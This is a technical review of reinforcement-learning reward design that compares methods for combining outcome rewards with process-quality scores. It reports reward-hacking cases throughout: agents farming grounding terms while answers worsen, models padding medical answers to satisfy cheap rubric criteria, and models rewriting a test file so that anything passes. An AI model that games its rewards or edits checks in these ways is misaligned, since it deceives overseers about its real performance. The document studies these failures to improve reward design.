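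Weng and colleagues tested whether the reversals did any harm by training a 4-billion-parameter model with GR³ and correcting only the advantages that had changed sign. They measured how much of the improvement from training on quality alone remained with shorter responses. Ordinary GR³ kept 75.5% of it. Setting the reversed advantages to zero raised this to 86.8%, flipping their signs back gave 83.6%, and restoring their original values gave 80.0%, all with responses about 31% to 33% shorter than those from training on quality alone.

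All three corrections helped, which suggests that the reversals were part of the problem. But the smallest improvement could be chance, since the average score had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points on this scale across three runs of ordinary GR³. Restoring the original advantages helped least, which is odd because that correction follows the quality scores most faithfully.

### QGLAS

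Weng and colleagues propose a method that cannot cause such reversals, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping, or QGLAS. It computes advantages from quality alone and considers length only afterwards. Among the responses with positive advantages, it finds the average length and gives a bonus to those that are shorter:

new advantage = A + λh

For responses with a positive advantage, h is 0 at or above the average length and rises to 1 at half that length or below. For all other responses, h is 0. The strength λ is larger when the favoured responses are closer in quality. The bonus is never negative and applies only to positive advantages, so it cannot change an advantage's sign.

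Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and lengths of 1,200, 800, 600 and 400 tokens. Subtracting the mean reward gives advantages of 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. The first two responses have positive advantages, and their average length is 1,000 tokens. With the paper's settings, a bonus of about 0.1 brings the second response level with the first. The other two are the shortest but get no bonus.

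Like GRPO's division by length, QGLAS modifies advantages, but it leaves negative advantages unchanged, so it cannot dilute a penalty. It also uses only differences between rewards, so unlike GR³ it does not need the rewards to be non-negative.

The main comparison covers two models on three benchmarks, which test instruction following, answering hard prompts and creative writing. It includes GRLC, a method from Nvidia that adds length terms to the reward. The table shows how much of the quality gain each method kept and how much it shortened responses compared with training on quality alone.

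| Method | Qwen3-4B: gain kept | Qwen3-4B: shorter by | GLM-4.7-Flash: gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QGLAS | 102.0% | 32.4% | 98.4% | 31.9% |
| GR³ | 75.5% | 32.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| GRLC | 74.9% | 31.6% | 68.3% | 31.5% |

For the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, QGLAS beat both alternatives with each of three random seeds. But the percentages are based on an average dominated by creative writing, which accounted for about nine-tenths of that model's gain from training on quality alone. Its creative writing score rose from 16.5 to 48.2 with that training. QGLAS raised the score further, to 50.5, which made up for small losses on the other two benchmarks. On the instructions benchmark, training on quality alone had already made both models worse than before training.

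Preserving signs accounts for only part of the advantage over GR³. A version of QGLAS with a fixed λ also preserved every sign but kept only 82.0% of the gain, with responses 30.2% shorter. Adapting the bonus to each group seems to matter at least as much as preserving signs. All these runs used GSPO, whose loss still contains a length bias according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, so the penalty on long responses with negative advantages may have been diluted even under QGLAS.

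Weng and colleagues assume that the quality scores are worth following when they argue for preserving signs, and they leave flaws in those scores to other methods. If a reward model overrates wordy answers, those answers will have positive advantages, and QGLAS will keep reinforcing them.

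## Adding the scores together: a constant incentive that can be farmed

Adding the process score to the outcome reward, instead of multiplying the two, avoids the sign problem. With R = r + wq, each extra unit of quality adds w whether the model succeeds or fails, so a lower process score never raises the reward, wherever the zero point lies. But because the reward for quality doesn't depend on the outcome, a model can collect it without succeeding.

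### How much accuracy a process score can buy

Suppose a success scores a and a failure scores −b. A polished failure with process score q_F outscores a careless success with process score q_S if

w·q_F − b > a + w·q_S

which happens whenever

w > (a + b) / (q_F − q_S)

With outcome scores of 1 and 0, a failure with a process score of 0.9 outscores a success with a process score of 0.2 once w exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. At w = 2, the failure earns 1.8 and the success 1.4. Process scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so every success outranks every failure if w is below a + b. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doubles the threshold to 2.86. A lower failure score therefore makes a sum safer, although it makes a signed product worse. The largest weight that *Reward Granularity in RLVR* tried is equivalent to w = 9. With outcome scores of 1 and 0, a failure then outranks a success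 if its process score is 0.12 higher.

A weight below the threshold does not prevent farming, however, because training favours whatever way of working pays best on average. If a way of working succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is

E[R] = (a + b)p − b + wq

A change that raises the process score by Δq and lowers the success rate by Δp increases the average reward whenever wΔq is greater than (a + b)Δp. Suppose w = 0.5 and the outcome scores are 1 and 0, so every success scores higher than every failure. Raising the process score by 0.1 then adds as much reward as raising the success rate by five percentage points. A model that focuses on solving the problem succeeds 60% of the time with an average process score of 0.5, so its average reward is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. A model that focuses on pleasing the judge succeeds only 45% of the time but has an average process score of 0.9,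 so its average reward is higher, at 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90.

Whether the model can make such trades depends on how easily it can raise q. In the stock-picking experiment, the sum kept the reasoning scores high without reducing returns in China. But adding step scores taught Ye and colleagues' model to pad its reasoning, and adding length penalties made models cut their answers short and do worse on the task.

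### A search agent that earned more and answered worse

Verma describes a fuller case of farming. The model, with 4 billion parameters, learned to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reward had five parts:

R = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

F1 measures the overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. The three penalties cover the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

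At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions matched the reference exactly. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was not the underlying problem.

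Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot, but the log for step 1,000 lists only about one query per question. The logged behavior fits the reward better, because a single search followed by an answer taken from the results is grounded, efficient and free of repeated queries. But this strategy fails on questions that need facts from several searches.

A small enough weight on the behavioural points can stop any particular combination of them from outscoring a correct answer. Verma therefore goes too far in saying that changing the weights could not have fixed this because some combination is always available without a correct answer. But the coefficients are a poor guide to how much each part counts. A part that varies widely between attempts can dominate the sum even with a small coefficient, so Verma recommends logging what each part contributes. Rescaling all the parts to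 equal variance before adding them did not help, because correctness then counted for no more than avoiding repeated queries.

Verma instead put the behavioural terms behind a gate:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding and penalty terms)

The multiplier F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the sigmoid function, is 0 for a completely wrong answer, so such an answer earns nothing for being well grounded. The multiplier is 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

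A smooth gate is useful because it gives partly correct answers partial credit for good behaviour. One reason given for it is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training doesn't need a differentiable reward, because it differentiates the probability of an attempt and treats the reward as a plain number.

The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that expects to fail can repeat the same search ten times without losing any reward. The penalties must stay small, or a correct answer can earn less than a wrong one. If the terms in brackets add up to −1.5, a perfect answer earns 1 − 0.73 × 1.5, or about −0.10, while a wrong answer earns 0.

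It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate. In a later comparison, a run with the ungated sum did not collapse, though its results declined, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier collapse. Training on F1 alone did collapse, and the agent made many needless searches, so the behavioural terms were useful even though the model could farm them.

The book also supplies good reasons to distrust its own numbers. Two evaluations of a later checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not explained the difference, which is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. Scores also vary between training runs with the same settings, by a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Verma's formula for the number of runs needed to detect a true difference Δ between two settings, with a standard deviation s, is

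n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² / Δ²

For a difference of 6.9 points, this gives about eight runs for each reward. Verma's account of the collapse and the gate rests on single runs. It is a plausible example of what can happen when the scores are added, but it doesn't measure how much a gate helps.

### Why cheap criteria are the best target

A medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence of how a model can farm the reward in rubric-based reinforcement learning. In this method, an AI judge checks a response against a list of criteria, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. The experiment has no separate outcome score, and the most important decision, such as sending a patient to the emergency room, is one of roughly thirty criteria.

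If the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

E[R] = Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ

Raising any pᵢ by a given amount therefore earns the same reward per unit of weight, however hard the criterion is. With equal weights, a reminder to stay hydrated is worth as much as the right decision about emergency care. A language model can easily add the reminder, but the decision takes clinical judgement that it may lack, so the easiest criteria are the best target.

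The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO, using three random seeds, and tested it on two sets of criteria from the HealthBench benchmark. Coverage, the share of question-specific criteria the model met, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. Appropriateness, its score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

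The size of the loss depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these figures, agreed with physicians' ratings almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a fall of only 8.2 points in appropriateness. But when two judges compared answers without seeing a rubric, both chose the untrained model's answer in most of the pairs they could decide.

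The incentive was visible before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that resemble what trained models do, and measured how the reward changed. They used three versions of the reward. The first adds up the criteria. The second sorts the same criteria, word for word, into groups that count only if every criterion in the group holds. The third, the paper's own method ProRubric, rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The changes are in points out of 100:

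| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the scores were summed, naming one item raised the total about eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. Deleting the advice had no more effect than a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore leave out the key advice, mention an extra term and score higher. Grouping removed the reward for naming items, but even under ProRubric, missing the key advice lowered the score only a little.

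This test is cheap and needs no training run, but it predicts harm only roughly. The researchers repeated it in three other domains, and measured appropriateness there with four general criteria:

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
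| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

Naming increased the reward most in medicine, where training did the most damage. In science, naming didn't increase the reward, yet appropriateness still fell. The paper attributes this drop to the reward for adding correct but unrequested material. But that reward was larger in the writing domain, where appropriateness improved, and the paper doesn't resolve this discrepancy.

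Several further training runs in medicine tested whether adding the scores was itself the problem. Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, while removing weight from formatting and duplicates, left it at 25.3. Tuning a sum may not fix it, since a model can make up for missing a critical criterion with triple weight by meeting a few more easy ones. Grouping the unchanged criteria raised appropriateness to 34.9, recovering about a third of the drop from the untrained model, and ProRubric reached 36.8 with higher coverage than the sum.

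*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the gap remains because ProRubric still adds scores across its groups. But a version with a single group, which adds nothing, reached only 36.9, and a single overall score from the judge reached 36.7. Addition therefore seems to account for only about two fifths of the loss. The rest occurred without any addition, perhaps because every version still rewarded the model for satisfying a long checklist.

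### Agents told to maximise the reward

Models can also pursue a process reward without any training on it. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, tested this with agents that build prediction models from tables of data. Apart from penalties, their reward is a weighted sum:

0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code quality

Serious violations, such as leaking the target into the training data, set the reward for that step to zero. A separate hidden test measures the final model's quality on a scale where 0 matches a trivial baseline and 1 matches a reference solution.

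The researchers ran eight language models on ten tasks, with 480 attempts per condition. They told some agents to maximise the process reward, either with or without naming its criteria. The table compares these agents with ones that simply worked on the task.

| Instruction | Reward | Hidden-test quality |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the task | 0.600 | 0.754 |
| Maximise the reward, criteria hidden | 0.602 | 0.704 |
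| Maximise the reward, criteria named | 0.614 | 0.715 |

The agents gained almost no reward, so they were not very good at farming it. But their hidden-test quality fell by 0.04 to 0.05, and the reward did not reflect this. If the performance term fell by as much, it lowered the reward by 0.02 to 0.03, and the other terms must have offset the drop.

In a harsher version with 120 attempts, the agents had instructions to treat the reward as the only goal and avoid solving the task. Their reward fell by 0.027 and their quality by 0.083. This is mildly reassuring about the reward, but training could find strategies that an agent with at most eight actions and no practice would miss.

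The reward is more clearly misleading as a way to choose between ways of organising the work. Among the seven main setups, agents without prescribed stages earned the highest average reward, 0.647, but had the lowest quality, 0.527. Their finished models were about as good as those of the best setup, but 31% of their attempts did not end in a valid submission.

### Centring the scores of wrong answers

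Rezaei Ravari and colleagues keep the addition but change what they add. Their method, PROGRS, prevents wrong answers from receiving a process bonus on average while still ranking them by quality. For each problem, it takes the following steps:

1. Sample a group of attempts, score each one 1 or 0 for correctness, and compute the usual GRPO advantage from these scores.
2. Give every attempt a process score S. A frozen process reward model scores each step, and PROGRS lowers the total if the scores jump around within windows of three steps.
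3. Subtract the average S of the group's wrong answers from the S of each wrong answer. Leave the scores of right answers unchanged.
4. Multiply the results by a weight λ and add them to the advantages.

The flawed solution to the maximisation problem described earlier now receives a bonus of 0.093λ instead of 0.736λ. If all four solutions in a group fail, with process scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, they receive 0.15λ, 0.05λ, −0.05λ and −0.15λ. If the process score were added to the outcome reward before GRPO divided by the standard deviation, the best of these failures would get an advantage of 1.34, however small the score's weight. PROGRS adds the process score after the division, so λ still controls the strength of the incentive.

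The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs:

| Test | Outcome only | Process score, not centred | PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3 | 30.8 | 35.1 |
| MinervaMath | 14.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 48.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
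| AIME 2025 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 10.7 |

Even the uncentred score helped on MinervaMath and AMC, which had the two largest gains in the middle of the table. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the uncentred score did slightly worse than no process score, but the centred score did clearly better.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value. That would hold if they subtracted a constant from every attempt. But they subtract it only from the wrong answers, which widens the gap between right and wrong answers by λ times the average process score of the wrong ones, which was about 0.56. Centring therefore also strengthens the incentive to be correct, which could explain much of the gain. A comparison with four attempts per problem fits this explanation. Subtracting one average from all the attempts, which leaves the gap unchanged, gave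 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

PROGRS can still reinforce a polished failure. If a share p of the group is correct, a wrong answer has a positive advantage whenever

λ × (S − average S of the wrong answers) > √(p/(1 − p))

With one right answer in eight, the bonus has to exceed 0.38, which the maximisation example would reach only with a λ above 4. In an all-fail group, the right-hand side is zero, so training makes every wrong answer with an above-average process score more likely. This is useful if the score reflects real progress towards a solution. If the judge gives a high score to a fluent but wrong argument, the model learns to repeat that argument on exactly the problems where the group has no correct answer to offset the error.

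The results for a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, were mixed. Trained with PROGRS, it scored 81.5% on MATH-500, against 77.3% for the better of two outcome-only runs, but 57.0% on AMC 2023, against 66.0%. The comparisons also leave out the compute needed to run the process reward model on every attempt.

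## Paying for quality only when the outcome is good

Adding the quality score to the outcome reward gives a model credit for careful-looking work whether or not the answer is right, so the model can earn more reward without getting better at the task. Gating gives that credit only when the answer is right. It is also the simplest way to fix a product that uses negative outcome rewards, because the developer only has to score failures as 0.

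### A gate is a product with outcomes of 0 and 1

If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the derivative of the product rq with respect to quality q is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. When quality does not affect the outcome, the average incentive to improve quality is p, the probability of a right answer. This incentive is weak on hard prompts, but it never turns negative, as it can under a signed product.

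Most gates in use also pay something for the right answer itself. Many of them fit the form

R = ar + wq[λ + (1 − λ)r]

where a is the payment for being right, w is the weight on quality, and λ is the share of the quality payment that a wrong answer keeps. With λ = 0 this is a hard gate, with λ = 1 it is a plain sum, and anything in between is a soft gate. An extra unit of quality earns w after a success and λw after a failure.

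Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, use a hard gate to train models on mathematical proofs. An AI judge decides whether the proof is correct and gives the reasoning a mark m from 1 to 5. The reward is

R = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, m/4) if the proof is correct

R = 0 if it is not

so a correct proof earns between 0.7 and 1. The questions state the claim to be proved, which means a model can copy the conclusion and pad the space before it with invalid steps. The judge's mark partly reflects fluency, so without a gate the padding would earn something.

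The gate in *StructReward* has more parts:

R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × match × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

"Match" is the share of the model's steps whose results agree with a reference solution, and "consistent" is 1 if the last step agrees with the stated answer and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are also 0 or 1.

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, multiply three scores to train a model that answers questions about images:

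R = 0.9 × (decision × reasoning × answer) + 0.1 × format

The decision score is 1 if the model chose correctly between reasoning at length and answering directly. The reasoning score averages three pass-or-fail checks on the logic, the facts, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Shu and colleagues describe the product as a logical AND, but it is slightly less strict, because a right answer that fails one of the three checks still gets two thirds of the full value.

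*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) uses a soft gate called causal process reward. It too concerns questions about images. F, between 0 and 1, measures how well the model's steps match a set of reference steps. It falls when the model adds steps that match no reference step or leaves reference steps out.

R = 0.65 + 0.35F if the answer is right

R = 0.3 × 0.35F if it is wrong

This is the general form with a = 0.65, w = 0.35 and λ = 0.3. The table shows what each reward pays for a response in the required format:

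| Reward | Right, best process | Right, worst process | Wrong, best process | Wrong, worst process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| *StructReward* | 1.21 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shu and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Barrios and Jin | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0 |

The formulas differ most in how they reward a right answer with the worst process, and the difference matters once GRPO subtracts the group mean. For example, a group of four attempts might contain a right answer that matches every reference step, a right answer that matches none, and two wrong answers. *StructReward* would give them rewards of 1.21, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.44. The second right answer therefore has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely. This sign reversal does harm if the solution was valid but took a different route from the reference,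 which the paper acknowledges can happen. With the rewards of Tu and colleagues, the same four attempts would earn 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, and both right answers would keep positive advantages.

The match score in *StructReward* also has a loophole. It divides matches by the number of steps the model wrote, so padding lowers the score but omitting steps does not. A one-step solution that only states the correct answer could get a perfect match score if the reference solution contains that answer as a step.

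### Correctness does not automatically come first

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply correctness by a style score. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the model's responses from a set of demonstrations, such as bug fixes by human programmers. The style score is the probability the discriminator assigns to a response being a demonstration. The paper argues that the product puts correctness first and needs no weight to balance the two scores.

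Correctness takes priority over style in a single attempt, since a wrong answer gets no reward, but not on average. The paper shows that the expected reward is the success rate times the average style score, so a model that halves its success rate and doubles its average style score has the same expected reward as before.

The two invented ways of working from the discussion of sums show what this can do:

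| Way of working | Success rate | Process score | Sum, r + 0.5q | Gated bonus, r + 0.5rq | Product, rq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 60% | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Please the judge | 45% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The sum slightly favours pleasing the judge, and the plain product favours it by a wide margin. Only the gated bonus favours solving the problem, because most of its reward is for being right. The gate gives no reward for a wrong answer, however polished, but the model can still trade some accuracy for more polish in the answers it gets right. The fixed reward for a right answer limits this trade.

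The quality factor also has to stay above zero. Damani and colleagues consider replacing the discriminator's probability D with log(D/(1 − D)), a common choice in this kind of training. If D is 0.2, that expression is −1.39, so a correct answer scores −1.39 and an incorrect one scores 0, and the model would get a higher reward by failing on purpose. This is penalty evasion with the roles reversed, since a negative quality score penalizes success just as a negative outcome penalizes quality. Damani and colleagues use D itself, which lies between 0 and 1.

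### How the gates performed

Tu and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on 105 problems and tested it on 46 others:

| Reward | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a mark of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The hard gate leads the soft gate by two test problems and no gate by three. Scores from its three training runs ranged from 43.48% to 47.83%. The paper reports eight other settings of the hard gate's two constants (0.6 and 4 in the formula above), which scored between 39.37% and 42.75%. Three of the eight did worse than the soft gate. Changing the constants therefore lowered the score about as much as removing the gate. The table compares the best of nine hard gates with one version of each alternative.

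Training used only two attempts per problem, so the hard gate makes a difference only when both answers are wrong. For a pair, GRPO's normalisation turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1, however small the difference. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one gets the +1 even without a gate, because a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3 and a right one at least 0.7 (assuming the same weights). If both are right, the gate has no effect. If both are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under the hard gate, while a reward without a gate gives the full +1 to the one with the higher quality score.

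The experiment therefore tests whether a model should learn from wrong answers with higher process-quality scores, and the result weakly suggests that it should not. By the same reasoning, a soft gate that only scales down the reward for wrong answers should produce almost the same updates as no gate. The paper gives no formula for its soft gate, so it may do something more complicated. If it doesn't, the difference of one test problem between the soft gate and no gate is probably noise.

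The paper defines the last column as the share of wrong answers that received a mark of at least 3, and treats it as the rate of reward hacking. The 0% can't be right on that definition. If no wrong answer reached 3, the highest possible average mark would be

0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 ≈ 3.37

even if every right answer got a 5. The paper reports an average of 3.89. More likely, the 0% counts wrong answers that earned a reward for a high mark, and a hard gate makes that number zero by construction. It is no evidence that the model stopped writing plausible but wrong proofs.

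Shu and colleagues compared their product with a plain average of the same three scores:

| Combination | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

A model trained without the reasoning score got 47.3 on MathVision and 61.4 on LogicVista, so averaging in the reasoning score was slightly worse than leaving it out, while multiplying by it helped. But the average gives the answer only a third of the weight. A wrong answer with sound reasoning and the correct decision earns 0.67, twice as much as a right answer with unsound reasoning and the wrong decision. A sum with more weight on the answer might have done better. The paper also gives a single score per benchmark with no measure of spread.

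### When the checker can be fooled

Damani and colleagues compared the product with the sum r + D on two tasks, and the choice mattered only on the second. In the first task, the model repairs a faulty Python program so that it passes a set of tests, and the style score favours small edits like those of human programmers. The product and the sum did about equally well on this task.

In the second task, Countdown code, the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It must write the expression into one file and return a second file, which contains the test, unchanged. It can cheat by rewriting the test so that anything passes, which earns an outcome reward of 1 without solving the puzzle. Multiplying the outcome reward by the process-quality score worked much better here than adding the two, though the paper shows the comparison only in plots.

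To see why there is a difference, suppose the discriminator gives cheating a style score of 0 and honest work 0.5, and an honest attempt solves the puzzle with probability p.

| Reward | Cheating | Honest attempt | Cheating pays better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, r + D | 1 | p + 0.5 | p < 50% |
| Gated bonus, r + rD | 1 | 1.5p | p < 67% |
| Product, rD | 0 | 0.5p | never |

The model solved about 20% of the puzzles before reinforcement learning, so with these numbers an honest attempt would earn 0.7 on average under the sum, while cheating would earn 1. Under the product, cheating earns no reward once the discriminator detects it.

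The gated bonus does worst because it rewards the apparent success and, unlike the sum, gives no reward for an honest failure. This reverses the earlier advice. A fixed reward for a right answer protects accuracy when the checker is reliable, but it rewards cheating when the model can fool the checker. Multiplying helps in Countdown because the quality score limits the outcome reward, not because a failure forfeits the quality reward. Bug fixing offered no equally easy way to pass the tests without fixing the program, and small edits raised the style score under either rule, so the two rewards encouraged the same behavior.

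Models trained with the product ended with a cheating rate of about 1%. The rate stayed above 96% in models trained first to imitate the demonstrations and then on the test result, even with a penalty for drifting from the imitating model. A tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. During training with the product, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues attribute the fall to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating, an adaptation a fixed judge could not make.

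### Rewards that still score wrong answers

Barrios and Jin's soft gate gives a wrong answer a reward of 0.105F. This reward still rises with quality, at 30% of the rate for a right answer, so there is no penalty to avoid. It is also too small for any wrong answer to outscore a right one.

However, the 30% holds only in groups that contain a right answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels the factor of 0.3, just as it cancels the weight in a sum.

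The paper compared several rewards on a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Reward | Accuracy | F on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.85% | 0.480 |
| Answer only | 44.30% | 0.429 |
| Sum | 44.92% | 0.426 |
| Soft gate | 41.40% | 0.633 |
| Soft gate with curriculum | 47.52% | 0.633 |

On its own, the soft gate made solutions match the reference steps much more closely, but accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than with the summed reward. Accuracy was higher than with the summed reward only when the soft gate was combined with a curriculum that first trained on answers alone and then moved from short solutions to long ones.

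Barrios and Jin credit the multiplicative form for the better reasoning, but the runs differed in other ways. The soft-gated runs used a technique that removes conflicts between the accuracy and reasoning updates, and the run with the sum standardised the reasoning score before adding it. That run eventually broke down numerically, but the addition was probably not the cause, because the run with the answer-only reward broke down too.

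Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, use gates in both directions. They train models to predict past events, such as stock returns, without using knowledge from after a cutoff date. If any attempt in a group cites later information, the reward for the whole group depends almost entirely on the number n of such claims, through exp(−0.5n). Prediction counts only when every attempt is clean, and then the reward is

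R = prediction × citation × evidence × depth

The citation factor is the share of the listed evidence that the reasoning cites, with a minimum of 0.2. The evidence factor rises to 1 at eight items, and the depth factor rises to 1 at 120 words of reasoning.

A better process never lowers this reward, because the prediction score lies between 0 and 1. In the stock task, the model ranks five companies by their future returns. The natural score is the rank correlation ρ between its ranking and the true one, but ρ runs from −1 to 1, so Zhang and Stadie rescale it to (ρ + 1)/2. If ρ is −0.6, the rescaled score gives a reward of 0.2 for a full set of evidence and 0.1 for half a set. With ρ itself, the rewards would be −0.6 and −0.3, so the model could halve its penalty by listing half as much evidence.

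The rescaling also rewards quality after bad predictions. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, so good process earns half the reward it would with a perfect ranking. A poor ranking (ρ = −0.6) with perfect process earns 0.2, slightly more than the 0.18 for an excellent ranking (ρ = 0.8) that cites only a fifth of its evidence. Multiplying process quality by a graded outcome rewards quality in proportion to success instead of only after success.

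*TEMPO* does have one negative branch, for outputs that a program can't parse. They receive a negative advantage, multiplied by

max(1 − 0.5ℓ, 0.3)

where ℓ is the output's length as a share of 32,000 characters, up to a maximum of 1. The longest malformed outputs therefore get half the penalty. (The paper's text gives 30%, but the formula never gets that low.) The reason for this leniency is that long malformed outputs usually contain useful reasoning with a formatting error at the end.

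If length does indicate useful work, the factor correctly gives better work a smaller penalty. But a model can very easily add length without doing useful work. A model that is likely to produce a malformed output could shrink the penalty by writing more, as one model did under the cosine reward.

### What a gate costs

A hard gate shares the main weakness of a reward for correctness alone. It provides no guidance from failed attempts and no signal when every attempt in a group fails. *StructReward* drops groups with equal rewards from the update. The hardest prompts lose the most signal. With two attempts per problem and a 30% success rate, both attempts fail 49% of the time.

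A developer can make failures rarer instead of rewarding them. Tu and colleagues do this by giving the model hints during training but not during testing. Each problem has two easier sub-questions that lead up to the final proof, and the hints are solutions to these sub-questions. If hints raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, the share of eight-attempt groups in which every attempt fails would drop from 43% to 6%.

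The same 7-billion-parameter model, always with the hard gate, reached 30.43% without hints, 39.13% with hints written by OpenAI's o3-mini and 45.65% with expert solutions. On three other models, hints taken from unrelated problems gave no consistent improvement, so the content of the hints seems to matter. The gains from hints and expert solutions are larger than the differences between the gates and don't require rewarding wrong proofs, but they depend on having problems with a suitable structure.

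Multiplying more scores together creates more ways to lose the incentive to improve any one of them. In a product of r, q₁ and q₂, the incentive to improve q₁ is rq₂, which is zero if either r or q₂ is zero. Under Shu and colleagues' reward, a model whose reasoning fails all three checks gains nothing by making the right decision about when to reason. Even without zeros, the product shrinks quickly as factors are added, so ten factors of 0.9 multiply to only about 0.35.

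This is why *SCOPE-RL* keeps each of its factors above zero. *TEMPO* sets a minimum of 0.2 on its citation factor for a similar reason, but this means a model that cites none of its evidence gets the same factor as one that cites a fifth of it. A factor of 0.2 + 0.8 × (share cited) would have the same minimum and reward every additional citation.

The remaining problem is that careful and careless work get the same reward when the model fails. The gate doesn't encourage carelessness on hard problems, as a signed product would, but it doesn't discourage it either. Even a small pressure from elsewhere, such as a length penalty, can then determine how carefully the model works. This matters mainly when the policy can predict which prompts it will fail.

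Earlier versions of *TEMPO* suggest how fast quality can decline when it isn't rewarded. The first version did not score citations, and within 50 training steps the share of evidence that the reasoning cited fell from 88% to 53%, while the model learned to write vague, safe-sounding evidence. A later version rewarded citations but not the amount of evidence or reasoning. The model's output fell from 7–9 items of evidence to 3–5, and from more than 150 words of reasoning to 60–80. Zhang and Stadie changed several things between versions, so the causes are uncertain. These versions also did not reward the neglected qualities after successes, whereas a gate withholds the reward only after failures. Quality should therefore decline more slowly under a gate, and mostly on prompts that the model can identify as hard.

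Verma's gate for the search agent has this gap too. One way to close it is to keep penalties for plainly bad steps outside the gate:

R = r(1 + wq) − c × (number of bad steps)

A repeated search then lowers the reward by c whether the answer is right or wrong, and failed attempts still get no reward for the quality of their process. The penalty must be based on something a program can check, because in a group where every attempt fails, GRPO would again scale the penalty up to full strength, however small c is, along with any errors in the count.

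## Confidence, abstention and invalid answers: when shrinking a loss is right and when it is an escape

When a reward multiplies a signed outcome by another factor, such as a process score, a model that expects to fail has a reason to lower that factor. For some factors, lowering it is the right response. Suppose a trading model chooses how much money to put on a stock, and its reward is the stock's return times the size of the position. If the model expects the stock to fall, taking a smaller position reduces both the penalty and the money lost. If the return is instead multiplied by a score for reasoning quality, the model can reduce the penalty by reasoning carelessly, but this doesn't reduce the money lost.

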